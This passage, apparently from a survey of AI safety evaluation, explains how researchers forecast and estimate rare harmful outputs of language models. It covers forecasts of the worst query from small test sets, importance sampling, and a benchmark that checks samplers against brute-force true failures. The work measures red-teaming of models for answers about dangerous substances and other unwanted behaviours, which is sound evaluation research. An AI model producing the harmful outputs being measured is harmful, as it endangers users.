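| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

In principle, this allows a forecast before any failure has occurred. In most of the researchers' tests, a failure was one particular harmful sentence or keyword. They could calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities, which let them measure a probability of one in a million without waiting for the failure to occur. When a failure can take many forms, the tester has to estimate each query's probability by sampling. A query that produces no failures in the sample gets an estimate of zero, which the formula can't use.

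The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of 50, so some misses were large.

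A smaller test came closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted any response that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which fails when attackers adapt or people find new uses for a model. They also fit a line to only ten points, so an unlucky evaluation set can change its slope. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude ahead, but a large service may receive billions of queries.

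Agreement between evaluation sets would not reveal a group of queries that follows a different pattern. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to such a group, and queries in the group cause a failure half the time. There is a 67% chance that four separate sets of 1,000 queries all miss the group. The four fitted lines may then agree well, but none will account for the roughly ten such queries expected among 100,000.

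Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast with their importance sampling estimates. They took 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests, used 30% of them to predict how bad the worst of the remaining 70% would be, and found the predictions reliable. They split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request had rewrites in both groups. The test therefore shows that one can forecast the effect of new wordings, but it doesn't show whether one can do the same for new subjects.

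### Checking a sampler against known answers

A tester with an independent source of true failures can check directly whether a sampler misses some of them. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built such a source by brute force in *PosteriorBench*. For each of 20 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, they drew 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model.

They then searched the billion responses for seven behaviours that a computer can recognise from the text alone, such as swearing, switching to Chinese or mentioning goblins. These stand in for more serious behaviour. They selected 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour as tasks, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For each task, they set aside 250 responses that showed the behaviour, which are exact samples of the model's "failures".

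A method competing on the benchmark has to build a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses. It receives only yes/no labels, because Xun and colleagues consider most unwanted behaviour to be of that type. They measure coverage by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true failures to the sampler's failures:

KL = the average, over true failures y, of log(P_F(y)/Q_F(y))

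Here P_F(y) is the probability of y among the original model's failures, and Q_F(y) is its probability among the sampler's failures. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match, and it grows when the sampler gives too little probability to failures the original model produces.

The earlier example with failure modes A and B shows how the benchmark differs from R-hat. Type B makes up 90% of the original model's failures but only 2 in 100,000 of the altered model's. Most of the true failures are therefore 45,000 times less likely under the sampler than they should be, and the divergence is 9.4. R-hat is close to 1 for the same sampler because it compares only batches of the sampler's own output. The benchmark takes failures from another source and checks how likely the sampler was to produce each one.

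No method came close to the true distribution with few runs of the model. The methods that needed the fewest runs, such as choosing the best of many instructions written by another language model, improved little beyond about 100,000 runs and stayed far from that distribution. An altered model of the kind Angell and colleagues used reached the required 10% on only 12 of the 21 tasks, though they had designed theirs for harmful answers, not goblins. Collecting real failures by ordinary sampling and training the model on them came closest to the true distribution. This took about a million runs to catch up with the methods that needed fewer, and it kept improving after that. However, it doesn't solve the problem of a failure that nobody has seen, because it requires collecting hundreds of real failures first.

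Xun and colleagues also used the samplers for importance sampling, with 960 draws per estimate. Estimates from the best instruction-based samplers were off by an average factor of 20 to 90. In theory, an accurate estimate takes roughly e^KL draws divided by the sampler's failure rate, and an estimate from fewer draws will probably be too low. The results fit this well. Of the 4,968 samplers that met the 10% requirement, 1,394 needed fewer than 960 draws by that formula, and their typical estimate was 7% too low. Most of the others underestimated the probability, and the more draws a sampler needed, the larger the underestimate.

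The samplers that Xun and colleagues tried on two models with about 30 billion parameters also had high divergences. On the small model, every method did worse when only a language model could judge the behaviour, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide.

This kind of check is possible only when ordinary sampling can supply the answers. Fifty million responses contain about 500 examples of a behaviour with probability 1 in 100,000. Collecting 500 examples of a failure with probability 1 in a billion would take about 500 billion responses.
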